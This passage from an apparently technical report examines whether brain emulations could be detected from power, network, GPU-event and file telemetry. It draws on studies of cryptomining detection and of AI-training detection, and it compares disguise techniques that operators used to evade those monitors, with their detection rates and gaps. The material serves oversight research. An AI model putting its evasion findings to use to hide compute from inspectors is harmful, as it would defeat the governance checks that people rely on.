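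The height of the level stretch is a poor indicator of what is running. Kurth and colleagues simulated the same microcircuit in three configurations on one server that drew about 200 watts at idle. The simulation added 210 watts when it used 64 cores on a single processor, and 390 watts when it used 64 cores spread over both processors, which gave each core more cache. Using all 128 cores added 330 watts.

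### Energy per synaptic event

Researchers compare machines by the energy they use each time a spike arrives at a synapse:

energy per synaptic event = average power × computing time ÷ number of synaptic events

The calculation covers only the steady phase. In Schöfmann and colleagues' 15-minute simulation, the chips used about 11,360 joules. The network produced 222.6 million spikes, and each reached an average of 3,880 synapses, for a total of 864 billion synaptic events. The chips therefore used about 0.013 microjoules per synaptic event.

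This figure has fallen greatly since 2018, according to results collected by Senk and colleagues and by Schöfmann and colleagues. The last column below gives a rough estimate of each system's power draw, assuming 960 million synaptic events per biological second.

| Year | System running the microcircuit | Real-time factor | Microjoules per synaptic event | Implied power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
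| 2018 | 12 servers | 2.47 | 9.9 | 3,900 |
| 2019 | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 1.0 | 0.60 | 580 |
| 2021 | 2 servers | 0.53 | 0.48 | 870 |
| 2023 | 1 graphics card for gaming | 0.27 | 0.074 | 260 |
| 2023 | 35 reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 920 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 | 0.013 | 290 |

Energy per event fell more than 700-fold in eight years. Part of the drop comes from measurement differences, because the Graphcore figure covers only the chips, while most of the others include memory or whole machines. Even so, hardware running the same simulated network has drawn anywhere from about 260 to 3,900 watts.

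A provider knows which hardware it has rented out and could look up the typical energy that hardware uses per synaptic event. Dividing the job's measured power by that figure would give a rough estimate of how many synaptic events it processes per second. The estimate is meaningless unless the provider already knows that the job is a neural simulation. It also depends on the network between the machines, because *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) found that communication delays affect energy use as well as speed.

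### Would sleep or a seizure show?

Brain activity changes a great deal over time, and a job whose power draw rose and fell in the same way would offer a strong clue that it was emulating a brain. No published measurement appears to compare the power drawn by the same simulated brain asleep, awake and in a seizure, so what follows is mostly inference from how simulators work.

Brette and colleagues split the work of simulating one biological second into two parts:

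work = (neurons × updates per second × cost of an update) + (neurons × firing rate × connections per neuron × cost of a delivery)

Only the work of delivering spikes depends on how often the neurons fire. Brette and colleagues consider a neuron that fires once per second and has 10,000 connections, simulated in 0.1-millisecond steps. Each biological second requires 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries. An update usually takes more computation than a delivery, so most of the work in this example doesn't depend on whether the neuron fires.

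Later measurements suggest that neural activity affects the workload more than this. Pronold and colleagues found that spike delivery, with its scattered memory reads, dominated the simulation time in the code they set out to improve. If delivery took three quarters of the time, doubling the firing rate would increase the total work by about 75 per cent.

However, a server already running at full capacity would handle extra work by taking longer over each cycle. A seizure might therefore lengthen the intervals between message exchanges while power draw hardly changed. Golosio and colleagues' measurements offer some support for an effect on timing. The real-time factor of their macaque model averaged 15.0 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and they link the variation to fluctuations in the model's activity.

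Power should follow activity more closely on hardware that gives each processing cycle a fixed length. *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019) models a chip of this kind, which drops to a low-power state when it finishes its work early and stays there until the next cycle begins. Energy per cycle then rises linearly with the number of synaptic events, so a simulated seizure should raise average power almost immediately. A power meter on such hardware could almost serve as a crude monitor of simulated brain activity.

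In deep sleep, waves of activity move slowly across the cortex, so a small region fires intensely while the rest is nearly silent. In the waking state, activity is lower but spread over the whole network. Pastorelli and colleagues simulated both states in networks of up to 46 million neurons and more than 70 billion synapses. They measured speed rather than power, and their simulator handled between 2.3 and 4.1 billion synaptic events per second across the two states and the connection ranges they tried.

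Because the simulator keeps neighbouring neurons on the same machine, a wave of sleep activity crossing the simulated cortex should load one machine after another. Readings from individual machines might show this even if the total stayed level. If the simulator instead spread neighbouring neurons evenly across machines, all of them would become busy and quiet together.

These waves are also slow enough for cheap meters to follow. In real brains they recur about once per second, so in a simulation running 32 times slower than real time, they would recur about every half-minute. A meter that takes one reading per second could easily follow them, but it could not follow the simulation cycle. This may be the most promising way to find a brain-specific signal in ordinary power readings, and it would be cheap to test. A monitor would still have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a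 program that pauses every half-minute to save its results.

There is less evidence about seizures. In Feng and colleagues' "epileptic" run, some groups of neurons fired in more irregular clusters than in the "normal" run, but the team published no power readings for either. If a seizure makes many neurons fire at once, both the deliveries and the messages should increase, by an amount that would depend on how much of the brain takes part.

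### Small brains and special hardware

If a simulation fits on one chip, network switches carry only the job's input and output, not its spikes. The microcircuit already runs on a single graphics card, almost four times faster than real time. As chips gain memory, simulations of larger brains will also fit on one chip, and their spikes will no longer appear in network traffic.

Some traces are visible only to somebody with access to the software on the machine. GeNN, a simulator that runs on graphics cards, starts four small GPU programs for every time step of the microcircuit. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and 0.27 seconds of running time per simulated second, it makes nearly 150,000 starts per second, a rate that a log of GPU activity could show. Other traces would cross the network. These include data exchanged between the simulated brain and a simulated body and surroundings, if those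 run on another computer, and any spike recordings that the user saves elsewhere.

Engineers design neuromorphic hardware specifically for networks of spiking neurons, so the workload can largely be inferred from the hardware. A provider that rents out SpiNNaker boards has little need for a detector to establish that its customers run spiking networks. The largest SpiNNaker machine has more than a million processor cores and sends spikes over its own network of links. An outsider could learn a good deal from a delivery note or a photograph of the racks.

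Such hardware may have no simulation cycle. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, represents each neuron with an electrical circuit whose voltage changes continuously, so it doesn't have to update its neurons step by step. Researchers have used it to run a reduced version of the microcircuit 10,000 times faster than real time. The hardware had room for 43 million synapses, while the full model has about 300 million.

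A neuromorphic machine isn't necessarily running a copied brain, since researchers also use these chips for robotics and for AI programs that communicate in spikes. Ordinary hardware might also be running a copied brain. The two fastest simulations of the full microcircuit ran on reprogrammable chips, which engineers use for many purposes, and on Graphcore chips sold for AI.

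## Evidence from cryptomining and unauthorised supercomputer jobs

Security researchers have spent years trying to recognise programs from the messages programs send, their power use and processor counters. Some wanted to check that scientists were using supercomputers for the work they had applied to do, and others to catch people mining cryptocurrency on machines they didn't own. Their detectors often score above 90 per cent, but most of the tests were easier than finding a brain emulation would be.

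### Scientific programs and their messages

At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop tried to identify 29 scientific programs from 1,681 logs of their MPI calls (*Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, 2012). A typical entry might show that one process sent another a 599,136-byte message 26 times. They described each entry with five numbers: the type of call, the sender, the receiver, the message size and the number of repeats. The entries did not include the messages' timing or contents.

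They compared three classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Naive Bayes treats the five numbers as separate pieces of evidence. A tree-augmented version also accounts for links between them, for instance that frequently repeated messages tend to be small. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the numbers.

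The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the classifier's matches that are correct) and recall (the detection rate).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with 90 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall has an F1 score of 72 per cent. The average F1 score was 80.7 per cent for naive Bayes, 88.1 per cent for tree-augmented naive Bayes and 88.3 per cent for the random forest.

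These scores are for single log entries, not whole jobs. A monitor could combine all the entries from a job and would probably do better. But entries from the same run could apparently end up in both the training and test data, which would make the test easier than recognising a new run.

None of the 29 programs simulated neurons. The closest was graph500, a benchmark that follows links through a large graph, which is a lot like delivering spikes. The tree-augmented classifier's score of 95 per cent on graph500 is encouraging, but this was the only graph program in the set, so the classifier had nothing very similar to confuse it with.

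Most errors were mix-ups between programs that do the same kind of mathematics or use the same software libraries. The hardest program to recognise was paratec, a materials science program with a recall of 63.1 per cent. About 11 per cent of its missed entries were misidentified as vasp, another materials science program. A neural simulator might be just as hard to recognise in a test that included several other graph programs.

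Whalen and colleagues expected better results from sorting programs into 13 broad families of computation. That wouldn't help much in detecting brain emulations, because a family defined by graph traversal would also include software that traces suspicious payments.

### One program, several patterns

The same program can send messages in different patterns when it runs on different data. Whalen, Peisert and Bishop mapped which processes exchanged messages in NAMD, a program that simulates molecules. Two arrangements of molecules produced clearly different maps.

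A companion paper, *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (2012), showed how much trouble this causes. Whalen, Engle and colleagues first tried to fit the map of one run exactly inside the map of another, but this matched only 26.6 per cent of pairs of runs from the same program.

Their best method compared how often each process used each type of MPI call, without using the map. Suppose a process makes 15 send calls, 20 receive calls and 5 calls that make it wait for the others, which are 37.5, 50 and 12.5 per cent of its calls. If the corresponding process in another run makes 18, 19 and 4 of these calls, a standard statistical test finds no significant difference, so the processes match. The method treated two runs as the same program when enough of their processes matched, and a threshold of about half worked well. Across 328 logs, it matched 92.3 per cent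 of pairs from the same program and wrongly matched 0.5 per cent of pairs from different programs.

This method might work well on NEST. Its processes make the same kind of exchange whichever brain they simulate, so their mix of calls should change little. But physics programs that reshuffle data among all their processes could have a similar mix. A simulator that sends spikes only to the processes that need them would have a different mix, so a monitor would need examples of both kinds of simulator.

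The method failed on general-purpose programs like Matlab, whose message patterns vary enormously because they run whatever their users write. A spiking network written in PyTorch would probably cause the same problem.

### Power readings from a rack

Unlike message logging, power monitoring does not require access to the software. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) attached one sensor to the power supply of a rack of 36 computers and recorded the current 120 times per second. They ran 12 benchmark programs 50 times each and trained a random forest on the readings.

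Precision and recall reached 90 per cent for most programs when each had the rack to itself. Other jobs on the rack generally made identification harder, though the best results were still 97 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall. These are strong results for a single sensor, but each benchmark had the same input every time, and nobody in the experiment tried to avoid detection.

At 120 readings per second, the sensor could also detect a rhythm of up to 60 cycles per second. That is fast enough for a simulation that runs 32 times slower than real time and exchanges spikes every millisecond of simulated time, but not for one that exchanges them every 0.1 milliseconds. Other jobs on the rack might still mask the rhythm.

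### Illicit jobs on graphics chips

In *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines*, Zou, Ge and colleagues (2020) asked only whether a job was authorised. The team, from Clemson University and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), used 83 authorised programs, mostly from standard benchmark suites, and 17 unauthorised programs from public code-sharing sites, including cryptocurrency miners and password crackers. They ran their tests on three generations of GPUs.

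The detector used regular readings of power, chip activity, memory use and memory traffic, along with a log of events such as when each small GPU program started, how long it ran and when data moved on or off the chip. A recurrent neural network, a type of AI model designed for sequences, combined the two kinds of data. The detector was over 95 per cent accurate, even though NVIDIA's monitoring tool lost about 30 per cent of the regular readings on average.

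Accuracy overstates detection performance here. If every program contributed equally to the test, a detector that labelled everything authorised would have been right 83 per cent of the time.

The event log is probably the most useful part for finding neural simulations, because it could show GPU programs starting at short, regular intervals, as they do in a simulator like GeNN. But a provider usually couldn't collect such a log from a tenant's virtual machine.

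The labels are less useful, because a neural simulation is scientific computing and a detector trained on these examples might well classify it as authorised. Whether a job is authorised depends on the computing centre's rules, which the telemetry does not record.

According to PNNL's *Safeguarding the Nation's Supercomputers* (2020), the team had no large collection of real misuse cases, so they chose programs they guessed illegitimate users might run. They intended the system to flag odd jobs for a human operator to examine. Anyone building a detector for emulations would similarly have to guess what those jobs would look like.

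### Identifying programs from their files

In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) used fuzzy hashes to identify programs from their files, without telemetry. A fuzzy hash divides a file into pieces and gives each piece a short code, so two versions of a program usually have similar hashes. For example, two versions of the malaria simulator OpenMalaria scored 79 out of 100 for similarity.

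The study's data came from a computing centre at the University of Basel and contained 5,333 program files in 92 categories. The classifier's average F1 score was about 90 per cent. To test it on unfamiliar software, the researchers left 19 categories out of training. The classifier correctly labelled 75 per cent of those files as unknown and misidentified the rest as known programs. Some of these mistakes were labelling errors, because one program appeared under two spellings.

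Fuzzy hashes could find a slightly modified copy of a neural simulator, which an ordinary hash would miss. But the method can't distinguish between programs that run through Python, as NEST usually does, because the file it examines is the Python interpreter. It also fails when someone has stripped the function names from a program. Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest examining the libraries that a program loads, which might solve the Python problem. *SIREN* (2025) is another project on recognising software on supercomputers.

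*Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that staff at many of the participating centres still find faulty jobs by checking job data by hand. These centres would need much better monitoring before they could look for emulations.

### Why miners are easier to catch

Mining a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin involves repeated guessing. The miner combines a block of transactions with a trial number and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a scrambled-looking value. If the value doesn't meet a target, the miner changes the number and tries again. The first miner to find a valid value earns newly created coins. Most miners join a pool, which hands out work and shares the rewards.

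This gives a detector several advantages, the first being that the calculation hardly varies. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (Sermchaiwong, 2025) describes repeated hashing as intrinsic to this kind of mining. A miner can't switch to a less recognisable hash function, because the currency's network would reject the results. The load also tends to be constant, since every guess requires the same work.

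A miner also has to exchange messages with a pool, directly or through an intermediary. Some detectors recognise the size and timing of these messages. This pattern is easier to disguise than the calculation, because a pool can change how it communicates without changing the currency.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* that the repeated calculation works well as a signature. ("HPC" here stands for hardware performance counters, not high-performance computing.) They recorded 28 kinds of events, such as cache misses and memory reads, ten times per second on two laptops. They tested 11 cryptocurrencies against 11 ordinary tasks, including video calls, 3D rendering and a molecular simulation.

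A random forest separated mining from the other tasks perfectly on one laptop and with 99.9 per cent accuracy on the other. Five seconds of readings were enough. The classifier also recognised Bitcoin mining software it hadn't seen in training, because all such software uses the same hash function.

However, a signature recorded on one laptop worked on another machine with the same processor but was useless on a machine with a different one. Gangwal and colleagues consider this manageable because manufacturers release only a limited number of processor models. A provider would have to record each mining algorithm once on each model it rents out.

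The argument that new currencies wouldn't be a serious problem depends on a financial incentive to publish. A mining algorithm has to become public before its currency can attract miners and gain value, so defenders have time to record its signature. Someone who writes a new neural simulator has no similar reason to publish it before using it.

### Miners that slow themselves down

Many illicit miners limit their processor use to avoid attention. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *CryptoGuard* by recording system calls. Their detector first counts each type of call across the whole machine. If the counts look suspicious, it examines the recent sequence of calls from each process to find the miner. The two stages together take about 85 seconds.

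The evaluation covered 123 samples of real mining malware. The F1 scores, averaged over two AI models, were 96.12 per cent for the first stage and 92.26 per cent for the second. The better model in the second stage scored 96.67 per cent.

The advantage over usage-based detection was largest when miners slowed down. The table gives F1 scores at four levels of processor use.

| Miner's processor use | CryptoGuard | Detector based on processor use |
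|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 98.15% | 33.33% |
| 25% | 97.67% | 33.33% |
| 50% | 98.34% | 98.00% |
| 75% | 98.13% | 98.00% |

One reason is that slowing down can leave its own traces. Some of the miners kept their processor use low by repeatedly pausing to let other programs run, and each pause involved a system call that the detector could count.

On a nearly idle machine, the monitoring raised processor use from 0.29 to 0.35 per cent. On web and database servers that Park and colleagues put under heavy load, it raised processor use by an average of 10.97 per cent. A provider with busy machines should probably expect an increase closer to the second figure.

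The detection scores also warrant some caution. The harmless programs were five common web and database servers, which are very different from miners. For the first stage, Park and colleagues trained their models on the first 168 seconds of the recordings and tested them on the last 90 seconds. The test therefore showed that the models could recognise the same activity a little later, which is easier than recognising a new miner or distinguishing mining from scientific software.

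System calls would probably be a poor way to detect neural simulations, which can run for long periods while making few of them. Trying to slow a simulation down might add some revealing calls, though.

### What carries over to neural simulation

Mining and neural simulation both repeat a short series of steps for hours or days, so a classifier trained on processor counters or GPU events has a fair chance of recognising either. A simulation lacks most of the other features that make miners easy to find.

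| Feature | Cryptomining | Neural simulation | Use for finding simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | Hashing | Simulation cycle | Good, with fast enough readings |
| Core calculation | A limited set of public algorithms | Many neuron models, synapse types and simulators | Limited to software similar to the training examples |
| Load | Nearly constant at full speed | Can vary with simulated activity | Uncertain |
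| Outside contact | Mining pool | None needed | None |
| Payment | Coins sent to a digital wallet | No payout; only the hardware bill | Little |
| Penalty for running slowly | Lower earnings | Longer wait | Weak |
| Labelled examples | Tens of thousands | Ordinary simulations, but no human emulation | Good for simulations in general |

The biggest problem is that brain emulation has no single algorithm. Bitcoin miners written by different programmers all compute the same hash function, but NEST and GeNN can simulate the same network with very different code, and a third simulator might update its neurons only when spikes arrive. Gangwal and colleagues' success with unfamiliar mining software therefore doesn't imply that a detector trained on NEST would recognise GeNN. Researchers could test this by leaving one simulator out of the training data and checking whether the detector still recognises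 it.

Some mining programs might also look like neural simulations. Monero, a currency popular with illicit miners, uses hash functions that depend heavily on memory, partly to stop specialised chips from dominating mining. Tekiner, Acar and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2021) that one of these functions relies on the processor's cache. A detector that only measured how busy the memory was could confuse this kind of mining with a large neural simulation. Counts of cache misses might separate them, because the simulation has far too much data to fit in the cache.

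The need to make money limits what an illicit miner can do to hide. Gangwal and colleagues point out that extra calculations to disguise a miner reduce the number of guesses it can make, and so its earnings. Someone running an emulation to study memory may not mind if disguising it doubles the running time, but a company selling conversations with an emulated person would, because its customers expect quick replies.

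Tekiner and colleagues collected about 20,000 samples of mining software and found more than 6,000 websites with mining scripts. Nobody could assemble a similar collection of brain emulations, but a detector could be trained on ordinary neural simulations instead, because telemetry probably can't distinguish a copied brain from a random network with the same size and activity. The simulations would need realistic neurons, synapses that learn and a simulated body, since those features could change the compute usage pattern.

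Making the examples would be straightforward. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, created 3,430 labelled jobs by running known AI models on a research cluster. One of their classifiers distinguished between 26 model types with 93 per cent accuracy, using a minute of GPU readings taken mid-run. Its accuracy was only 82 per cent when it used the first minute of each job, perhaps because different programs load their data in similar ways. A neural simulation might likewise be easier to identify once it has finished building its network.

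A monitor could also learn what each user normally runs and flag anything else, which would avoid the need for examples of emulations. Copos and Peisert cite studies in which between 10 and 50 programs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the work at many supercomputing centres. At such a centre, an emulation might stand out even if the detector hadn't been trained to find one. But so would every other new program, and almost none of them would be emulations, so staff would spend most of their time investigating ordinary research. This approach would be almost useless in a commercial cloud, where customers start unfamiliar software all the time.

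## Evidence from detecting machine-learning training

AI training resembles brain emulation more closely than cryptomining does, because neither training nor emulation has a single algorithm. Developers train many kinds of model, with different software and on different chips, and a training detector has to recognise all of them. Several teams tested such detectors in 2026, prompted by proposals for international limits on training powerful AI models. Inspectors could enforce these limits only if they could tell training from other computing, including inference, the use of a trained model.

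### One training step

Training repeats a short sequence of stages, called a step, many thousands of times. For a language model, a step usually goes like this:

1. Forward pass. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next word.
2. Backward pass. The program works back through the model and calculates how each weight contributed to the errors.
3. Weight update. The program changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

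When several GPUs share the job, they also have to combine their results before the update. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can't avoid this extra energy use without doing less training. That is true for any one page, but a monitor doesn't know how many pages the chip has processed, and heavy inference also uses a lot of electricity.

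The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic doesn't reliably identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 ways of running AI models without training them, and 101 had a ratio within the range for training. Detectors therefore depend heavily on how the readings change over time.

A neural simulation lacks most of what these detectors look for.

| Feature of training | Simulation with fixed synapses | Simulation that learns |
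|---|---|---|
| Backward pass, about two thirds of the arithmetic | None | Usually none |
| Weight update, once per step | None | Small changes at active synapses, spread through spike delivery |
| Regular step, about once a second in large jobs | Simulation cycle, often hundreds or thousands of times a second | The same |

A training detector should therefore not flag most neural simulations. That suits an inspector looking for AI training, but it does not help find emulations.

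A training detector might well flag one stage of building a brain emulation. Researchers can fit a simulated network to recordings of real neurons with the same method used to train AI models, which involves a backward pass and a weight update. A team might spend months on this fitting, but the signs of training would disappear once it started running the finished emulation.

### Readings from the chip

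Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 in which the training was disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptomining, video rendering and idle chips.

The detector used nine readings per second from each GPU. Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 features from these readings for each 30-second window, such as the average power and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest then classified each window as coming from a training run or not. It classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly, flagging 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the others. It worked almost as well with five-second windows.

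All the windows from one run went into either the training data or the test data, never both. This makes the test harder than CryptoGuard's, in which the detector only had to recognise a later part of the same recordings.

The detector also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, accuracy on that model's undisguised jobs was still above 99 per cent. Gangwal and colleagues' mining signatures, by contrast, were useless on a different processor. The variety of chips in the training data probably explains much of the difference, because detectors trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. A detector for neural simulations should therefore be trained on recordings from as many kinds of chip as possible.

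These results come from single machines with at most eight GPUs, all made by NVIDIA. The tests also left out some common data-centre work, including running AI systems that serve many users at once. A human-scale emulation would need thousands of chips, so its readings might differ from any in this collection.

### A probe on the power cable

An outside sensor can detect training too. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables supplying one NVIDIA H200 GPU and took about ten million readings per second for five seconds at a time.

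The researchers made 930 ordinary recordings. Most were of 17 language models during inference and three kinds of training, and the rest were of 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, and each test used language models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have scored 55 per cent.

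The clearest sign of training was the weight update. During this stage the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so it briefly draws less current than in the forward and backward passes. This dip doesn't occur during inference. The detector was 95 per cent accurate even when the probe took only about 38,000 readings per second.

A neural simulation might produce similar dips, because every simulation alternates between updating neurons, which takes more arithmetic, and delivering spikes, which mostly involves waiting for memory. If these stages draw different amounts of current, the probe could pick up the simulation cycle. The dips would not come from a weight update, because even a simulation that learns has no separate stage in which it rewrites the whole network.

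The probe should be fast enough. It responds to frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, and a simulation running 32 times slower than life goes through about 310 cycles per second. Nobody seems to have checked whether the current changes during the cycle.

The detector's good results transferred poorly in a retest. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt it from the published recordings and tried it on new ones from the same model of GPU. One version learned only from ordinary recordings and completely missed one of three hidden training runs. Another version, which also learned from disguised training, caught all three but misclassified as training every window of prompt processing, the stage in which a language model reads a user's request.

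Kimpson's rebuilt detector was only 91 per cent accurate on the original recordings, and the measuring equipment was set up differently, so Gargiulo and Kulp's version might have done better. Still, a detector trained on one laboratory's neural simulations would need testing on another's before anyone relied on it.

### A meter for the whole data centre

An inspector may have no access to individual chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on a facility's power supply could reveal a large training run. In such a run, all the GPUs calculate simultaneously and then exchange results simultaneously. Power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second.

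The rhythm isn't perfectly steady, because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow signals with a drifting frequency. It works roughly as follows:

1. Cut a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second slices.
2. For each slice, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
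3. Look for a strong signal that continues from slice to slice, allowing its frequency to change gradually.

The detector scores each possible path through the slices and keeps the highest score:

score = (total signal strength − frequency steps moved) ÷ number of slices

Signal strength is the natural logarithm of the power at the chosen frequency divided by the median power across the search range. A steady rhythm with three times the median power scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If its frequency shifts by one step (0.0625 cycles per second) every four slices, its score falls by 0.25 to 0.85. The alarm threshold was about 0.91, so the detector would flag the steady rhythm but not the shifting one. A stronger rhythm could shift further and still set off the alarm.

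The detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. A simpler method that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately.

Two meter readings per second were enough, as long as each averaged the power over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

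These results all come from simulated power data. Published measurements support the simulated training pattern, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference and haven't compared it with real recordings. Real data centres might produce more or different false alarms.

### Could a simulation look like training?

A facility meter detects a repeating pattern of power use, but programs that don't train a model can also produce one. Kimpson and colleagues used a more elaborate detector, which combined several measurements of each simulated recording, and tested it on five loads that weren't training. These included a repetitive non-AI program, regular bursts of requests to an AI system and the oscillation of a chip's power controller. The detector labelled each load as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings.

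Kimpson and colleagues created the non-AI program by making the power changes in their simulated training pattern more gradual, so the result for that program is less surprising than it sounds. The test shows that the detector can't separate programs with similar power patterns, but not how often real scientific programs have such patterns.

Most neural simulations would repeat too quickly to cause this confusion. The time between exchanges is the exchange interval multiplied by the real-time factor, so a simulation with a 0.1-millisecond interval would fall within the detector's search range only if it ran about 5,900 to 33,000 times slower than real time. With a 1-millisecond interval, it would have to run about 590 to 3,300 times slower.

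The largest network simulated by Ammendola and colleagues may have exchanged spikes about 1.2 times per second, close to the usual rhythm of AI training. A facility meter would detect these exchanges only if power fell noticeably during each one. Power might not fall much, because processors often stay busy while they wait for messages.

Simulated brain activity could also produce a power rhythm in the search range. Slow waves in deep sleep recur about once a second, so a sleeping emulation run in real time might draw power in pulses at that rate, and an inspector could mistake it for a training run. This would require power draw to follow the simulated activity, which is plausible on some hardware but untested.

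The tracking method might be more useful if engineers adapted it to look for simulations. The length of a simulation cycle can vary with neural activity, so a detector that follows a drifting rhythm would work better than one tuned to a fixed frequency. They would need a much faster sensor, probably close to the chips, because power supplies smooth out rapid changes before they reach the building's meter.

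### The missing test

None of these studies mentions a neural simulation among its workloads. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 scientific computing runs. The two examples they give are Fourier transforms, which break signals into frequencies, and n-body simulations, which calculate how objects such as stars move under each other's influence. They grouped these runs with cryptomining and video rendering. If their detector worked as intended on a neural simulation, it would put the simulation in that group too, and a monitor would learn only that the job wasn't AI.

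Three of Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI programs resemble parts of spike delivery, though probably by accident. One read from random places in memory, one wrote to random places, and one multiplied a sparse matrix by a vector. But each ran alone in a continuous loop, whereas a brain simulator combines such operations with neuron updates and message exchanges. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulated data centres contained only AI work, except in a separate test of false alarms.

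Filling this gap would take fairly little work, since Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 ordinary recordings total only about 78 minutes. Researchers could run several GPU simulators of spiking networks on the same kind of chip, add the recordings to the published collection and train a detector with a fourth category. They should vary the networks' size, firing rate and neuron type, and include some networks that learn. They should also leave each simulator out of training in turn to test whether the detector recognises unfamiliar software.

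I expect such a detector to distinguish neural simulation from AI training quite easily, but to have much more trouble distinguishing it from graph programs and particle codes.

 It would still be worth having, because at present nobody can put a number on either.

### Results under disguise

All three teams also tested operators who tried to hide their training. The table gives the detection rates and what hiding cost the operator.

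| Study | Disguises tested | Most disguises | Hardest disguises | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 families | 92.2% detected on average, including the hardest | 43–87% detected | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 4 | At least 99% detected for three of them | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule | Training 28–69% slower |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 8 | At least 95% detected in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of five-minute recordings detected; 87% of runs caught within a day | 93% more computing for the same result |

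The figures for Rahman and Tajdari and for Gargiulo and Kulp are for detectors trained on other disguises but not the one being tested. Before Rahman and Tajdari's detector was trained on any disguised runs, it caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the disguise. After it was trained on examples of a particular disguise, it caught every run that used that disguise.

A detector trained only on ordinary neural simulations would have seen no examples of disguised ones. Its developers could create disguised simulations to train it, but they would have to guess how a real operator might hide one.

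Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule checks for the dip in current during a weight update. It works because even a well-hidden training run has to update its weights. A simulation with fixed synapses has no weight updates, so detecting it would require another activity that is equally hard for a simulator to avoid. The exchange of spikes is the obvious candidate, at least for networks too large to fit on one chip.

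Kimpson and colleagues' results show the value of watching for longer. They combined the evidence from successive five-minute recordings by giving each one a score:

evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

Here p is the share of ordinary recordings that look at least as much like training as the new one. The monitor multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If a recording looks more like training than 99 per cent of ordinary ones, p is 0.01 and the score is 5. Five such recordings in a row give a product of 3,125, which is enough to raise an alarm. A typical recording has a p of 0.5 and a score of about 0.7, so it lowers the product.

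This method caught 87 per cent of the best-hidden runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. The other 13 per cent went undetected, and for most of these the evidence wasn't growing, so more time wouldn't have helped. An emulation might run for months, which would give a monitor many recordings to combine, but combining them helps only if the detector can pick up at least a faint difference in each one.

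The losses don't carry over to emulation. The 93 per cent figure reflects how much less a very small language model learned from the same amount of computing, and a simulated brain with fixed synapses isn't learning anything.

### Checking a job against its description

The chip and cable detectors learned from examples of training, and the facility-meter method searches for a rhythm typical of training. Kimpson tried the opposite approach, in which the monitor records only the work an operator has declared and flags anything different. This could suit brain emulation well, since nobody has a human emulation to record.

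The declared work in Kimpson's experiment was a small language model answering requests, plus idle time. A current probe recorded one H200 for 23.4 hours. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, without having learned from any examples of it. When Kimpson ran the check continuously, it also caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds.

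Kimpson's method was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time while undeclared non-AI work, such as programs limited by memory speed, was running. A detector trained to recognise AI training raised no alarm. This is the most relevant result for emulation because it suggests that if an operator declared a chatbot service but ran a neural simulation, Kimpson's method would have a good chance of detecting it, while a training detector probably wouldn't.

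This kind of alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Training and non-AI programs received almost the same scores, so the monitor would have to investigate to find out what was running. The method also can't catch a laboratory that declares simulations of random spiking networks and then runs a copied brain of the same size and activity, because the two should have nearly identical traces.

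The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy service. The check depends on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of them, the check flagged all prompt processing. When the reference came from a few minutes of a single day, the check flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

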